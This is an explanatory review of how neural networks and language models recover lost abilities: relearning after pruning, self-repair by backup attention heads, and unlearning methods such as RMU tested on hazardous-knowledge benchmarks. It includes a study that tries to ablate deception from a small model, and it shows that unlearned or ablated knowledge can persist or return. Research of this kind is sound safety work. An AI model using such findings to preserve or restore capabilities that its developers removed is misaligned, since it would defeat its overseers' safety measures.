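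The improvement holds on average, but particular damage can have the opposite result. If the damage is (0.4, −0.3), the weights become (1.4, 1.7), and the output for (0.6, 0.8) is still 2.2 because the two errors cancel. Practising (1, 0) repairs the first weight, so the errors no longer cancel and the output falls to 1.96. For these two inputs, practice helps in about 61 per cent of the directions of damage. Stone and Jupp give an average of 68 per cent over all pairs of inputs.

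In a larger network, relearning several associations removes the damage along several directions. Stone and Jupp proved that if a network has n weights and relearns n₂ associations with random inputs, then on average:

fall in squared error on an unpractised association ÷ error before practice = n₂ / n

In a network with 100 weights, relearning 50 associations removes half of the error on the other 50. Two random inputs to a network of this size are almost perpendicular, so each practised association contributes little, but the 50 contributions add up. In simulations with 100 weights, the results clustered closely around a half. With two weights, the average gain was also a half, but individual runs varied widely and some got worse. The proof requires the network to have at least as many weights as associations.

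Spare weights reduce the effect. Relearning 90 associations removes 90 per cent of the error in a network with 100 weights, but only 9 per cent in a network with 1,000. The formula assumes random inputs, and under that assumption relearning a few facts would restore very little in a language model with billions of weights. In a trained language model, however, related facts produce overlapping patterns of activity, so the angles between them are smaller than those between random inputs. Researchers have since tested directly whether unlearned facts return when a language model is trained on other facts.

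How much the network recovers also depends on whether it is retrained on its original answers. If the damaged network in the example learned to answer 3 instead of 1 to the input (1, 0), its first weight would rise to 3, and its error on the unpractised input would grow from 0.7 to 1.6. Stone and Jupp proved that learning new associations brings back less of the old ones, on average, than relearning some of them does.

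### Recovery through unrelated tasks

New associations can still help somewhat, as Harvey and Stone (1995) had already argued in *Unicycling Helps Your French*. The title comes from their deliberately fanciful example of a student who has forgotten some French and improves by learning to ride a unicycle. They warn students not to take it literally, because the effect would require both skills to use the same connections in the brain.

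They treat every possible setting of the weights as a point in space. At point A, the network performs the old task perfectly. Damage moves the network to point B, at a distance r from A, and training on an unrelated task then moves it in a straight line towards a third point, C. If this line passes through the sphere of radius r around A, at first the network gets closer to A and its performance on the old task improves.

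Suppose C is 1.41 times as far from A as B is. In two dimensions, 75 per cent of the possible starting points lead into the circle. In three dimensions, about 85 per cent lead into the sphere. The proportion approaches 100 per cent as the number of dimensions increases. To reach C, the network has to lose the particular errors that took it to B, and with many weights, random errors are very unlikely to point towards C.

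Harvey and Stone tested this on a network with 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units. It first learned 100 pairs of binary patterns. In one experiment, they damaged what it had learned by training it on five new pairs, and then trained it on another five. After one pass through the last five pairs, performance on the original 100 had improved in 241 of 380 runs, or 63 per cent. The proportion dropped below half after the fifth pass. In the other experiment, they caused the damage by adding random noise to the weights. Performance improved in 248 of the 380 runs after one pass, and the proportion stayed above half for all 50 passes.

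The geometry predicts improvement in almost every run for a network with about 2,000 connections, so the real effect was much weaker than predicted. Harvey and Stone attribute the gap to their simplifying assumptions, such as training that moves in a straight line. They counted how many runs improved but not by how much. The 380 runs also reused one original task and 20 sets of new pairs, so they are less informative than 380 independent experiments. Another possible explanation for the improvement, which Hinton suggested to them, is that new training makes the network's outputs less extreme. This can reduce the squared error without restoring any memory.

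Some evidence suggests that free-lunch learning occurs in people. In a 2001 experiment by Stone, Hunkin and Hornby, volunteers learned the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard. After forgetting some of the positions, they relearned a portion, and their memory for the other letters also improved. Other studies have failed to find the effect. Psychologists have also found an opposite effect, part-set cueing inhibition, in which seeing some items from a learned list makes the others harder to recall.

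The type of damage can reverse the result in networks as well. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, Stone and Jupp (2008) shrank all the weights uniformly towards zero instead of changing them randomly. They proved that relearning some associations then makes the others worse on average.

The same two inputs show why. Suppose the practised input (1, 0) should produce 1, and the unpractised input (0.6, 0.8) should produce either 2.2 or −2.2, with equal probability. If all the weights shrink by half, the output for the unpractised input becomes 1.1 or −1.1, and the squared error is 1.21 either way. Relearning the practised input raises the first weight from 0.5 to 1, which adds 0.3 to the output for the unpractised input. This reduces the squared error to 0.64 if the correct answer is 2.2 but increases it to 1.96 if the correct answer is −2.2, so the average rises from 1.21 to 1.30.

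Researchers often ablate a component by setting its weights to zero. If they choose which weights to zero at random, the ablation both shrinks the weights on average and adds random variation, so neither proof alone predicts what retraining will do. Both proofs also apply only to linear networks, and language models are not linear. The proofs explain how knowledge spread across many weights can return without practice, but only an experiment can show how much will return in a particular model.

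### How fast modern networks regain a pruned ability

Researchers have since removed parts of much larger networks and retrained what was left. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) used three small language models from 2019, including DistilBERT (66 million weights) and DistilGPT2 (82 million). They fine-tuned each model to find names in news text and label them as people, places, organisations or something else. They then ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, pruned the top half by setting their weights to zero, and retrained the model on the same task.

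They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the names and labels them more accurately. As a control, they also pruned a random half of the neurons in DistilGPT2. The figures are averages over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
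|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 6 epochs | 0.926 | 0.495 | 0.436 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability to label names and regained most of it within two epochs. Lo and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated the experiment with the neurons most tied to people's names. It is less clear that they had removed a concept. The scores in the table cover all four kinds of name, so pruning DistilBERT's "place-name neurons" had also nearly destroyed its ability to label people and organisations. In DistilGPT2, pruning the place-name neurons did less harm than pruning random ones, but it should have done more if they carried the concept. DistilBERT had no random control, so removing any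 half of its neurons might have had the same effect.

DistilGPT2's final scores were higher than its original ones, but pruning probably did not cause the improvement. The original model had only three epochs of fine-tuning and may have had more to learn.

Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, tested whether a network needs its damaged units back to recover. They used an image network that recognised 1,714 people by their faces and sorted objects into 423 categories. For each task, they identified the 20 per cent of units in the last convolutional layer (the last layer that scans the image for visual patterns) whose loss most harmed performance. Switching off the face units reduced accuracy on faces from 92.5 to 30.5 per cent.

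They then retrained the network in two ways. In some runs, they disabled the units only at the start, so that training could bring them back into use. In others, they kept the units disabled throughout, which is closer to a stroke, since dead tissue can't relearn. Accuracy on faces returned to its original level or above in both cases. The network also recovered fully when they permanently disabled both the face units and the object units. Accuracy on a task declined only if they left that task out of the retraining.

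The original units were therefore not necessary for face recognition. But they all came from one layer, and the earlier layers, which had learned to extract useful features from images of faces, remained intact. The network could have recovered by learning a new way to use those features. Miao and Dobs propose disabling face units across several layers to find out where recovery stops.

### Where the recovered ability ends up

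Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer had the most neurons that responded strongly to place names, about 22 per cent of the total. After retraining, it had 9 per cent, and layer 4, two layers earlier, had the most, at 20 per cent. In GPT-2, the third model, these neurons ended up spread fairly evenly across the layers. Lo and colleagues conclude that the concept moved from later layers to earlier ones.

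Their measure supports a weaker claim. It ranks the neurons in a model against each other, so some neurons always rank highest, even if none represents places well. The average rank also remained highest in DistilBERT's last two layers. The figures for DistilGPT2 are inconsistent, because the last layer of the undamaged model has about 26 per cent of the place-name neurons in the main experiment and 7 per cent in the experiment with random pruning. This difference is as large as the change Lo and colleagues attribute to retraining.

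Lo and colleagues also compared the words that activated each neuron most before pruning and after retraining. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian" before pruning. After eight epochs of retraining, "Bronze" and "Egyptian" were still among its top words, joined by the place-related words "Maltese", "Malaysian" and "Nordic". DistilBERT neurons that came to respond strongly to place names had often responded to similar words already, but Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a definite link because the neurons varied widely. The pattern resembles the whisker cells that Zeiger and colleagues studied, in which experience strengthened an existing response. In DistilGPT2, most neurons kept similar meanings whether or not they came to respond to places.

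Miao and Dobs tested whether the recovered ability depended on the original units. They retrained a network in which those units were free to recover, then disabled them again. Disabling the object units did about as much harm as it had the first time, so the network was using them again. The network relied on the original face units more after retraining on both tasks than after retraining on faces alone. Miao and Dobs suggest that competition between the tasks leads a network to reuse its specialised units.

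The researchers disabled the object units in networks that had recovered face recognition while their face units were kept off. Object recognition fell by about the usual amount, and they infer that the networks had not used the object units to recover face recognition. But to test this, they would have needed to measure how disabling the object units affected face recognition. If accuracy on faces fell further than it does in an undamaged network, the object units would have taken on some of the work. They also did not identify which units had started responding to faces, so the recovered ability may depend on a new group of specialised units or on many units that each contribute a little.

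### What the retraining data teaches

The English training data that Lo and colleagues used contains about 15,000 sentences with 7,140 labelled place names, so two epochs gave the pruned model more than 14,000 examples of the task. The undamaged model had learned the task in three epochs, so relearning it in two is not obviously faster. Comparing the pruned model with a never-trained reference, pruned in the same way and trained on the same sentences, would show whether relearning was faster than first learning. Researchers could also use Hinton and Sejnowski's method and leave some of the place names out of the retraining of both models.

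In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of retraining data. They used OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 layers. Each layer contains 64 small networks called experts, and a router activates eight of them for each word or word fragment. To simulate aphasia, they overwrote the weights of selected experts with random values. They then froze these experts so that further training could not repair them, and retrained the intact ones.

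Wang and colleagues chose which experts to damage by testing them one at a time on two tasks. In the grammar test, the model had to prefer a correct sentence to an incorrect one. In the meaning test, it had to judge how similar two sentences were, and its score was the correlation between its judgements and those of humans. Damaging one expert in the first layer reduced the meaning score from 0.57 to 0.45. This expert and three others were among the 15 most important for both tasks, so the researchers left all four intact to keep the two simulated disorders distinct.

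Damaging the top 10 per cent of the remaining experts that affected grammar lowered accuracy from 75.4 to 57.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Retraining on a collection of everyday conversations raised it to 65.4 per cent, recovering about 44 per cent of the loss. Accuracy was higher when more of the collection was used. In a second model, damaging 20 per cent of the experts that affected meaning lowered the score to 0.09. Retraining on the same conversations raised it only to 0.21, recovering about a quarter of the loss.

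Training on items from the tests gave very different results. Wang and colleagues trained the damaged models on 70 per cent of the items and tested them on the other 30 per cent. The models scored 98.9 per cent on grammar and 0.62 on meaning, both higher than the undamaged model's scores. A damaged model can't recover more than it lost, so at least part of this improvement was new learning. The grammar test consists of 26 sets of about 1,000 sentence pairs each, so the training portion would have contained hundreds of examples of each type of problem.

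Retraining on the conversations gives better evidence of recovery because they resemble the tests less. But they are still ordinary English and could have taught the intact experts some grammar. Wang and colleagues did not retrain an undamaged model on the same conversations, so we don't know how much its score would have risen.

The damaged experts had random weights but remained active, and the router could still select them, so they added noise to the calculations of the intact ones. Some of the original drop may therefore have come from this noise disturbing the intact experts, as when Otchy and colleagues disrupted a rat's skill by suddenly changing the activity of its motor cortex. During retraining, the intact experts could have improved by learning to cancel the noise, without acquiring any of the lost functions. Repeating the experiment with the damaged experts' output set to zero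 would show how much of the loss the noise had caused.

The retraining data causes the most difficulty in an experiment on deception. In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) tried to remove deception, defined as giving a false answer when the prompt asked for one, from DistilGPT2. He used 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements written by GPT-4. To find the relevant parts of the network, he trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activity down into features, patterns that are sometimes easier to interpret than individual neurons.

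In each of ten cycles, Kapelko scored the features by how strongly they responded to false statements compared with true ones, and removed up to 50 of the highest-scoring. He then fine-tuned the model for five epochs on the false statements alone. The score fell after each removal and returned to its earlier level or higher during fine-tuning. The model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from about 41.5 to 56.5 over the ten cycles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so a higher figure means worse predictions. He concludes that deception is spread through the network and entangled with its general language ability.

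The experiment does not establish this, because the fine-tuning taught the model the behaviour that the ablation was meant to remove. A model that had never produced a false statement could have learned to do so from the same data. The score also measures how features respond to false statements, not how often the model produces them. It divides a feature's strongest response to any false statement by its average response to true ones, so a feature unrelated to truth could score well above 1.

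Kapelko acknowledges that removing random features as a control would have strengthened the evidence. The rise in perplexity needs a control as well. Most of it occurred during fine-tuning, and training a small model repeatedly on 1,000 similar sentences can make it worse at predicting other text even without ablation. Fine-tuning an undamaged copy on the same statements for the same number of epochs would show how much of the rise the ablations caused.

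## Language models that keep working when attention heads are ablated

The pruned models that Lo and colleagues studied needed retraining before their performance returned, but self-repair involves no relearning. It occurs while a component is ablated and ends as soon as the researcher restores that component.

### Direct and total effect

Most language models process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The heads copy information from earlier words to the current position, and the MLP, a block of neurons, transforms the information at that position. Each head and MLP adds its output to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this list into a score, called a logit, for each possible next word. Words with higher logits are more probable.

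Because the components' outputs add up, researchers can calculate each component's contribution to a logit. A component's direct effect is what it adds to the logit with all other components held fixed. Its total effect is the change in the logit when researchers ablate it and let everything downstream respond.

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the correct word's logit. If nothing else changed, ablating the head would lower the logit by 2.0. If the logit falls by only 0.6, later components have offset the other 1.4:

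share offset = (2.0 − 0.6) / 2.0 = 70 per cent

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues described an early example in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied how GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", the name that appears only once. Some heads detect the repeated name, and others steer attention away from it. Heads called name movers then copy the remaining name to the output, while negative name movers lower that name's score. The researchers speculated that the negative name movers limit the penalty for a confident mistake.

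When they ablated the name movers, several heads that normally do little of this copying, which they called backup name movers, began to do it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later measured how much the backups contribute. In the intact model, the correct name's logit exceeded the other name's by 2.57. Ablating the three main name movers reduced this margin only to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

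To check that this rise mattered, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers again but held the backup heads at their normal outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, the superadditive pattern that a double-lesion test is designed to detect.

The backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, as Rushing and Nanda (2024) point out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, so they are closer to degenerate parts than to duplicates. They also start copying names if researchers feed them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This suggests that the name movers' output normally suppresses them and that ablation unmasks them, much as Sprague's second operation unmasked visual orienting in cats. The evidence is indirect because the earlier stream also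 lacks everything else that the layers in between would have added.

### The Hydra effect

Kevin Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so that training favours networks with spares. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-weight version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla that was trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it might still encourage it.

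They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that names the baseball player Honus Wagner and asks for his sport. For each prompt, they ablated one whole layer of attention heads or one MLP at a time, replacing its output with its output from a different prompt. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation could also damage later computations that used the missing output. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller.

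McGrath and colleagues found two changes that explained the difference. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed more to the answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. The second change was in the late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely word but lowered it less after the ablation. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The balance between them shifted with depth, and when the researchers ablated layer 23 of the model's 32, almost the entire response came from the MLPs.

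McGrath and colleagues used two toy functions to show how different mechanisms can hide the loss of a component. The output y is the sum of an early component x and a later one f. In the intact model, x equals the input u:

y = x + f(x, u)

erasure: f = −x

self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

Let u be 2. Under erasure, the intact output is 2 − 2 = 0, and it stays 0 after an ablation sets x to 0. Under self-repair, the intact output is 2 + 0 = 2, and it stays 2 after the ablation because f now supplies the 2 that x supplied before. Ablating x changes the output in neither case, but under erasure there was nothing to preserve because the output was already 0.

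A partial version of either function can produce the 70 per cent in the earlier calculation. In the table, a head adds 2.0 to a logit. The later component either subtracts 70 per cent of whatever the head adds, or adds 1.4 only when the head is missing.

| | Partial erasure | Partial self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6 | 2.0 + 0 = 2.0 |
| Head ablated | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1.4 = 1.4 |
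| Later component ablated | 2.0 + 0 = 2.0 | 2.0 + 0 = 2.0 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 |

Ablating the head causes a drop of 0.6 in both columns, so this measurement alone can't distinguish partial erasure from partial self-repair. The difference matters to a developer who wants to remove the ability, because ablating the head removes the whole contribution under partial erasure, but under partial self-repair most of it remains until the developer also ablates the later component.

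### Individual heads and ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers and tested only factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several models, using up to a million words and word fragments of general training text. Many heads in later layers had a smaller total effect than their direct effect implied. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, even for the same head. Sometimes the correct word's logit rose after the ablation.

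Some of the repair occurred even when no attention head or MLP came after the ablated head. Rushing and Nanda traced this to normalisation. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains has more influence. If r is the original size divided by the size after the ablation, and the head's replacement output adds nothing to the correct word's logit, then:

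change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit − r × direct effect

Suppose the correct word has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and r is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2 per cent difference in size offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss, even though no other component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider this figure rough, partly because they had to cap extreme values.

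They also traced some of the MLPs' response to individual neurons. These neurons normally lower the correct word's logit, and they lower it less once the head that raised it is ablated. A few of them can have a large effect. The last MLP in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet when one head was ablated, at least one neuron offset 10 per cent or more of the head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. But different neurons respond to different text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that offset the ablation most in more than 16 per cent of the cases examined.

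Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have one simple explanation. They tentatively suggest that many layers refine a running guess about the next word, so a later head may do a job that no earlier head has done. This would explain the backup name movers, but Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that other kinds of head don't seem to have backups.

### Does ablation only release an existing opposition?

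In the preprint *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair does have a single explanation. In their view, the components that seem to repair the damage were already opposing the ablated component before the ablation. When its signal weakens, their opposition weakens in proportion, so no component has to detect the damage or switch on.

A single ablation can't test this claim, because a component that switches on when the signal disappears and one that responds gradually may look the same when the signal is either fully present or absent. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the signal in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model judged whether statements were true or false. The researchers paired every true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted.

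In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict. They called these the core. They then set the core to chosen values and described each value as a dose, λ:

λ = 2 × (v − m) / (a − a′)

Here v is the value the neuron is set to, a is the core's normal value on the statement, a′ is its value on the partner statement, and m is the midpoint between a and a′. Suppose a core neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m is 4. Leaving it at 6 gives a dose of +1. Setting it to 4 gives 0, which removes the difference between true and false, and setting it to 2 gives −1, which reverses the signal. Setting it to zero, as researchers often do in an ablation, gives −2. This does much more than remove the signal, because the neuron then indicates "false" more strongly than it would on the false statement.

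The dose of a standard ablation also varies between prompts, because a and a′ vary. This may explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda observed.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later neuron, or a single direction in the output of a head or MLP, contributed to the correct verdict. To do so, they replaced its value with the one it took on the partner statement and recorded how much the verdict weakened. They proposed that the contribution E follows a straight line:

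E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is the part of a component's contribution that does not depend on the core's signal, and γ is the slope of the contribution with respect to that signal. A component with negative γ is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens, while one with positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on and so contributes less as it weakens.

For true statements, one Gemma neuron contributes its own term, −0.33, plus its slope, −0.73, times the dose. In the intact model, where the dose is +1, it contributes −1.06 and so opposes the correct answer. At a dose of 0 it contributes −0.33, and the verdict regains 0.73. At −1 it contributes +0.40, which supports the correct answer, because the neuron still opposes the core and the core now indicates "false".

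The core could influence 81 of the later neurons and directions that the researchers selected. Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These proportions do not describe the models as a whole, because the researchers chose components whose weights linked them to words such as "true" and "lie".

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9 per cent of the component's range. This is good evidence against an abrupt switch but weaker evidence for a straight line, because a slightly curved line through the same three doses predicted the new measurements considerably better. Beyond −1, the responses levelled off and the straight line no longer fitted them.

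The weights alone also partly predicted the size of a slope. Slopes tended to be larger where a later component's input weights were closely aligned with the core's output (rank correlation 0.73). This supports the idea that the connection exists before any ablation. However, the alignment predicted the components' ordinary contributions about as well as their slopes.

Ahmad and colleagues then returned to the names task in GPT-2 Small, using two name movers as the core. Ten of the heads documented in earlier research came late enough for the intervention to reach them. Seven followed the line, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a negative name mover and was seven times the size of the next. McDougall and colleagues had shown in 2023 that this head lowers the score of whatever word the model is currently predicting, which they called copy suppression. Five of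 the other six were backup name movers. The count of seven is somewhat fragile because two of these heads no longer qualified when the researchers left the intact model out of the fit.

Most of this evidence comes from a single true-or-false task with one-word answers, so it doesn't show how components respond while a model writes a longer text.

### Opponents and substitutes

The dose experiments cast doubt on the idea that a special mechanism switches on after damage, but they do not show that every component that seems to repair the damage has merely stopped opposing the answer. A negative slope shows that a component contributes more as the signal weakens, but the component may have supported the answer from the start. For example, a component whose own term is 1.0 and whose slope is −0.3 contributes 0.7 in the intact model and 1.0 once the signal is gone. It supports the answer throughout,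 so most people would call it a backup.

The backup name movers seem to be of this kind. Gong and colleagues found that, as a group, they already supported the correct name in the intact model and that their support tripled after the ablation. A component that only stops opposing the correct name can raise its contribution no higher than zero, so this can't explain the increase. The negative name mover with the steepest slope fits the claim much better. The two research groups used different measures, so their figures can't be compared directly.

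Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the sources of repair on the same task in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 Small. They ablated the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name, and the rest of the model restored 0.97 of the lost margin. Copy-suppression heads supplied 0.32 of this by opposing the name less. The remaining heads and the MLPs supplied 0.51, and normalisation supplied most of the rest. Some of the 0.51 may also come from reduced opposition, because it is the net change across many components and late MLPs often oppose the most likely word. Reduced opposition accounts for at least a third of the repair in this example, and possibly much more.

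Evidence from ordinary text also suggests that standing opposition is common. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had just added, especially in the first two-thirds of the stack. When the researchers strengthened a layer's output, the next layer's opposition increased nearly linearly. The pattern was absent early in the training of OLMo 7B and had begun to appear about a fifth of the way through, so the model learns it.

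When Patrawala and colleagues removed a layer's output completely, the next layer sometimes added output in the same direction. That looks more like substitution than reduced opposition, though they caution that such a large change puts the model in a state it never encounters in normal use. They also found no opposition between adjacent layers in GPT-2, the family where researchers discovered backup heads. So opposition from the next layer can't explain self-repair in general, even if individual GPT-2 heads oppose one another.

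### Several circuits for the same behaviour

A circuit is a set of components that carries out a particular behaviour. Researchers often look for circuits by ablating components one at a time and keeping those whose loss impairs the behaviour. If either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, this search may discard both. Chen and colleagues (2025), cited by Gong and colleagues, compare such arrangements to an OR gate in electronics and show that standard searches can miss them. Chen and colleagues add a second kind of test, which starts with a corrupted model and restores one component at a time. Restoring either of the two then brings the behaviour back.

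A circuit can also describe the intact model well yet fail to predict what happens after damage. Gong and colleagues tested this by removing the name movers and comparing how much the full model and a proposed circuit each lost. The gap was 0.47 for a circuit without the backups. Adding eight heads chosen by their own method reduced it to 0.24, and adding eight chosen by a different method reduced it to 0.18. For the circuit that earlier researchers had documented, which included backups, the gap was 0.30.

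More than one set of heads can therefore account for the same response, and the set with the lowest gap isn't necessarily the real backups. When the researchers ablated the set that scored 0.18 along with the name movers, the model's predictions on unrelated text changed more than three times as much as with their own selection. The 0.18 set probably included heads that also do other work.

Gong and colleagues also looked for backups to induction heads, a different kind of head that continues a sequence from earlier in the text. In all eight other models they tested, the heads they selected completed the circuit better than randomly chosen ones. In five of these models, the selected heads also did better than the next most active induction heads. In the other three, the next most active induction heads did at least as well as the selected ones, so the choice of circuit was again not unique.

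### Removing an ability and its backups

Testing components one at a time can mislead a developer in two ways. A head that contributes a lot to an ability may seem unimportant because other components offset its loss, and a backup may seem irrelevant because it does nothing until that head is gone. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can give exactly the same results as a useless component in every test that examines single components of the intact model. The total effect still correctly measures how much performance a particular ablation removed, but a small total effect doesn't prove that the component had little to do with the ability.

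A full test must therefore ablate the backups too, but trying every combination of heads soon becomes impractical. Even GPT-2 Small, with 144 heads, has 487,344 possible groups of three. Gong and colleagues start from a known set of important heads. They measure the effect of ablating each remaining head, first with that set intact and then with it ablated, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. With three name movers as the starting set, this takes 284 measurements.

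Their method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 per cent of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67 per cent of the time. When they started from other groups of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure was about 40 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. The backups were therefore responding specifically to the loss of the name movers.

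One round of the search may not be enough. The backup heads' direct effect rose by 1.11 after the loss of the name movers, but preventing that rise lowered the margin by only 0.57, probably because other components offset the rest. A developer would need to add the newly important heads to the set and repeat the search until no other head gained importance.

The developer should also check whether each component supports or opposes the ability before ablating it. Some components respond strongly to an ablation because they were suppressing the answer. Deleting one could strengthen the ability, especially if other components still support it.

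Larger models may offset less of the damage. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models trained on the same data, ablating enough heads in each to remove 0.5 of direct effect. The model with 410 million weights offset all of this loss, while the one with 12 billion offset only about a quarter, partly because it had less suppression to release. The larger model's copy-suppression heads lowered the margin by about 5 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent in the smaller one. The comparison covers only the names task and one trained model of each size.

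Smaller self-repair does not necessarily make an ability easier to remove. In the 12-billion-weight model, holding the main backup heads at their normal outputs raised the damage from 0.58 to 0.88, so these heads were still limiting the damage. One head supplied most of the backup response in the 1-billion-weight model, but the response came from 34 heads in the largest model, so a developer would have to find and ablate many more heads.

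## Unlearned knowledge that returns with further training

Most unlearning methods train the model further, with an objective that penalises it for reproducing the unwanted material. The training changes whichever weights reduce that penalty, so the developer does not have to search for individual components and their backups.

### How the main methods work

The developer needs two collections of text. The forget set contains the knowledge to remove, and the retain set contains other material, on which the model should perform as before.

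Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. It raises the loss, a measure of prediction error, on the forget set by making the correct next word less probable. On its own it soon damages the rest of the model, so developers usually add a term for the retain set. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the combined objective, gradient difference, as:

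loss = −(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

Training minimises the total, so the minus sign drives the first loss up. The number α sets how strongly the developer protects everything else.

The first term has no natural stopping point. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, illustrate this with a question about which book by an invented author reflects his father's work as a radiologist. They scored three answers by their log-probability under the original model, where 0 means certainty and lower scores mean less likely answers. The original model's correct answer scored −0.01. A model retrained without the author's data made up a plausible title, which scored −1.00. The answer from a third model, which had collapsed into repeating the word "keen", scored −1.50. An objective that only lowers this score favours the gibberish over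 the made-up title, although the retrained model shows what real forgetting would look like.

Preference-style methods adapt the training that teaches chatbots to favour some answers over others. One version rewards the model for replying "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses only examples of answers to avoid. It compares each answer's current probability with that in the original model, and suppresses the answer less strongly as it becomes less likely. This prevents the loss from growing without limit, but Lu and colleagues point out that NPO can still favour improbable gibberish.

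Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, targets the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes on as the model processes text. Let h be the activations at a chosen layer for one word or word fragment, and h₀ the activations at the same place in an unchanged copy of the model. Let u be a random direction, which stays fixed throughout, and c a number that sets how far to push. The loss is:

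L = average over hazardous text of ‖h − c·u‖² + α × average over other text of ‖h − h₀‖²

The first term pulls the activations for all hazardous text towards the same arbitrary point, so later layers receive little usable information about the text. The second term penalises any change in the activations for other text. Suppose a layer has only two activations, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the arbitrary point is (6, 8). If a hazardous passage produces (1, 2), the first term is 5² + 6² = 61, and it shrinks as the activations approach (6, 8). If an ordinary sentence used to produce (3, 1) and now produces (3, 2), the second term is α × 1. RMU changes the weights of only a few layers, so anything the other layers store about the hazardous subject remains.

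Li and colleagues tested RMU on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that they wrote as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so a successful method should bring the score close to the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing, while leaving scores on general tests almost unchanged. A low WMDP score alone doesn't show whether the knowledge was erased or only suppressed.

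### Training on some forgotten facts restores others

Deeb and Roger define erasure by asking what would have happened if a fact had been different. The World Health Organization began in 1948. If it had begun in 1949, the original model's weights would be slightly different. After complete erasure, nothing in the weights should depend on which year was correct. With Y for the answer, θ for the original weights and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, the mutual information between them must be zero:

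I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test that can reveal surviving knowledge. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth.

The test works only if the facts are independent, as Hinton and Sejnowski's withheld words were. Knowing the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of an unrelated one, so if the model starts to correctly answer questions about the second event, the information must have been in its weights already. The tester can also retrain the model for longer, because retraining on some independent facts doesn't teach it the others.

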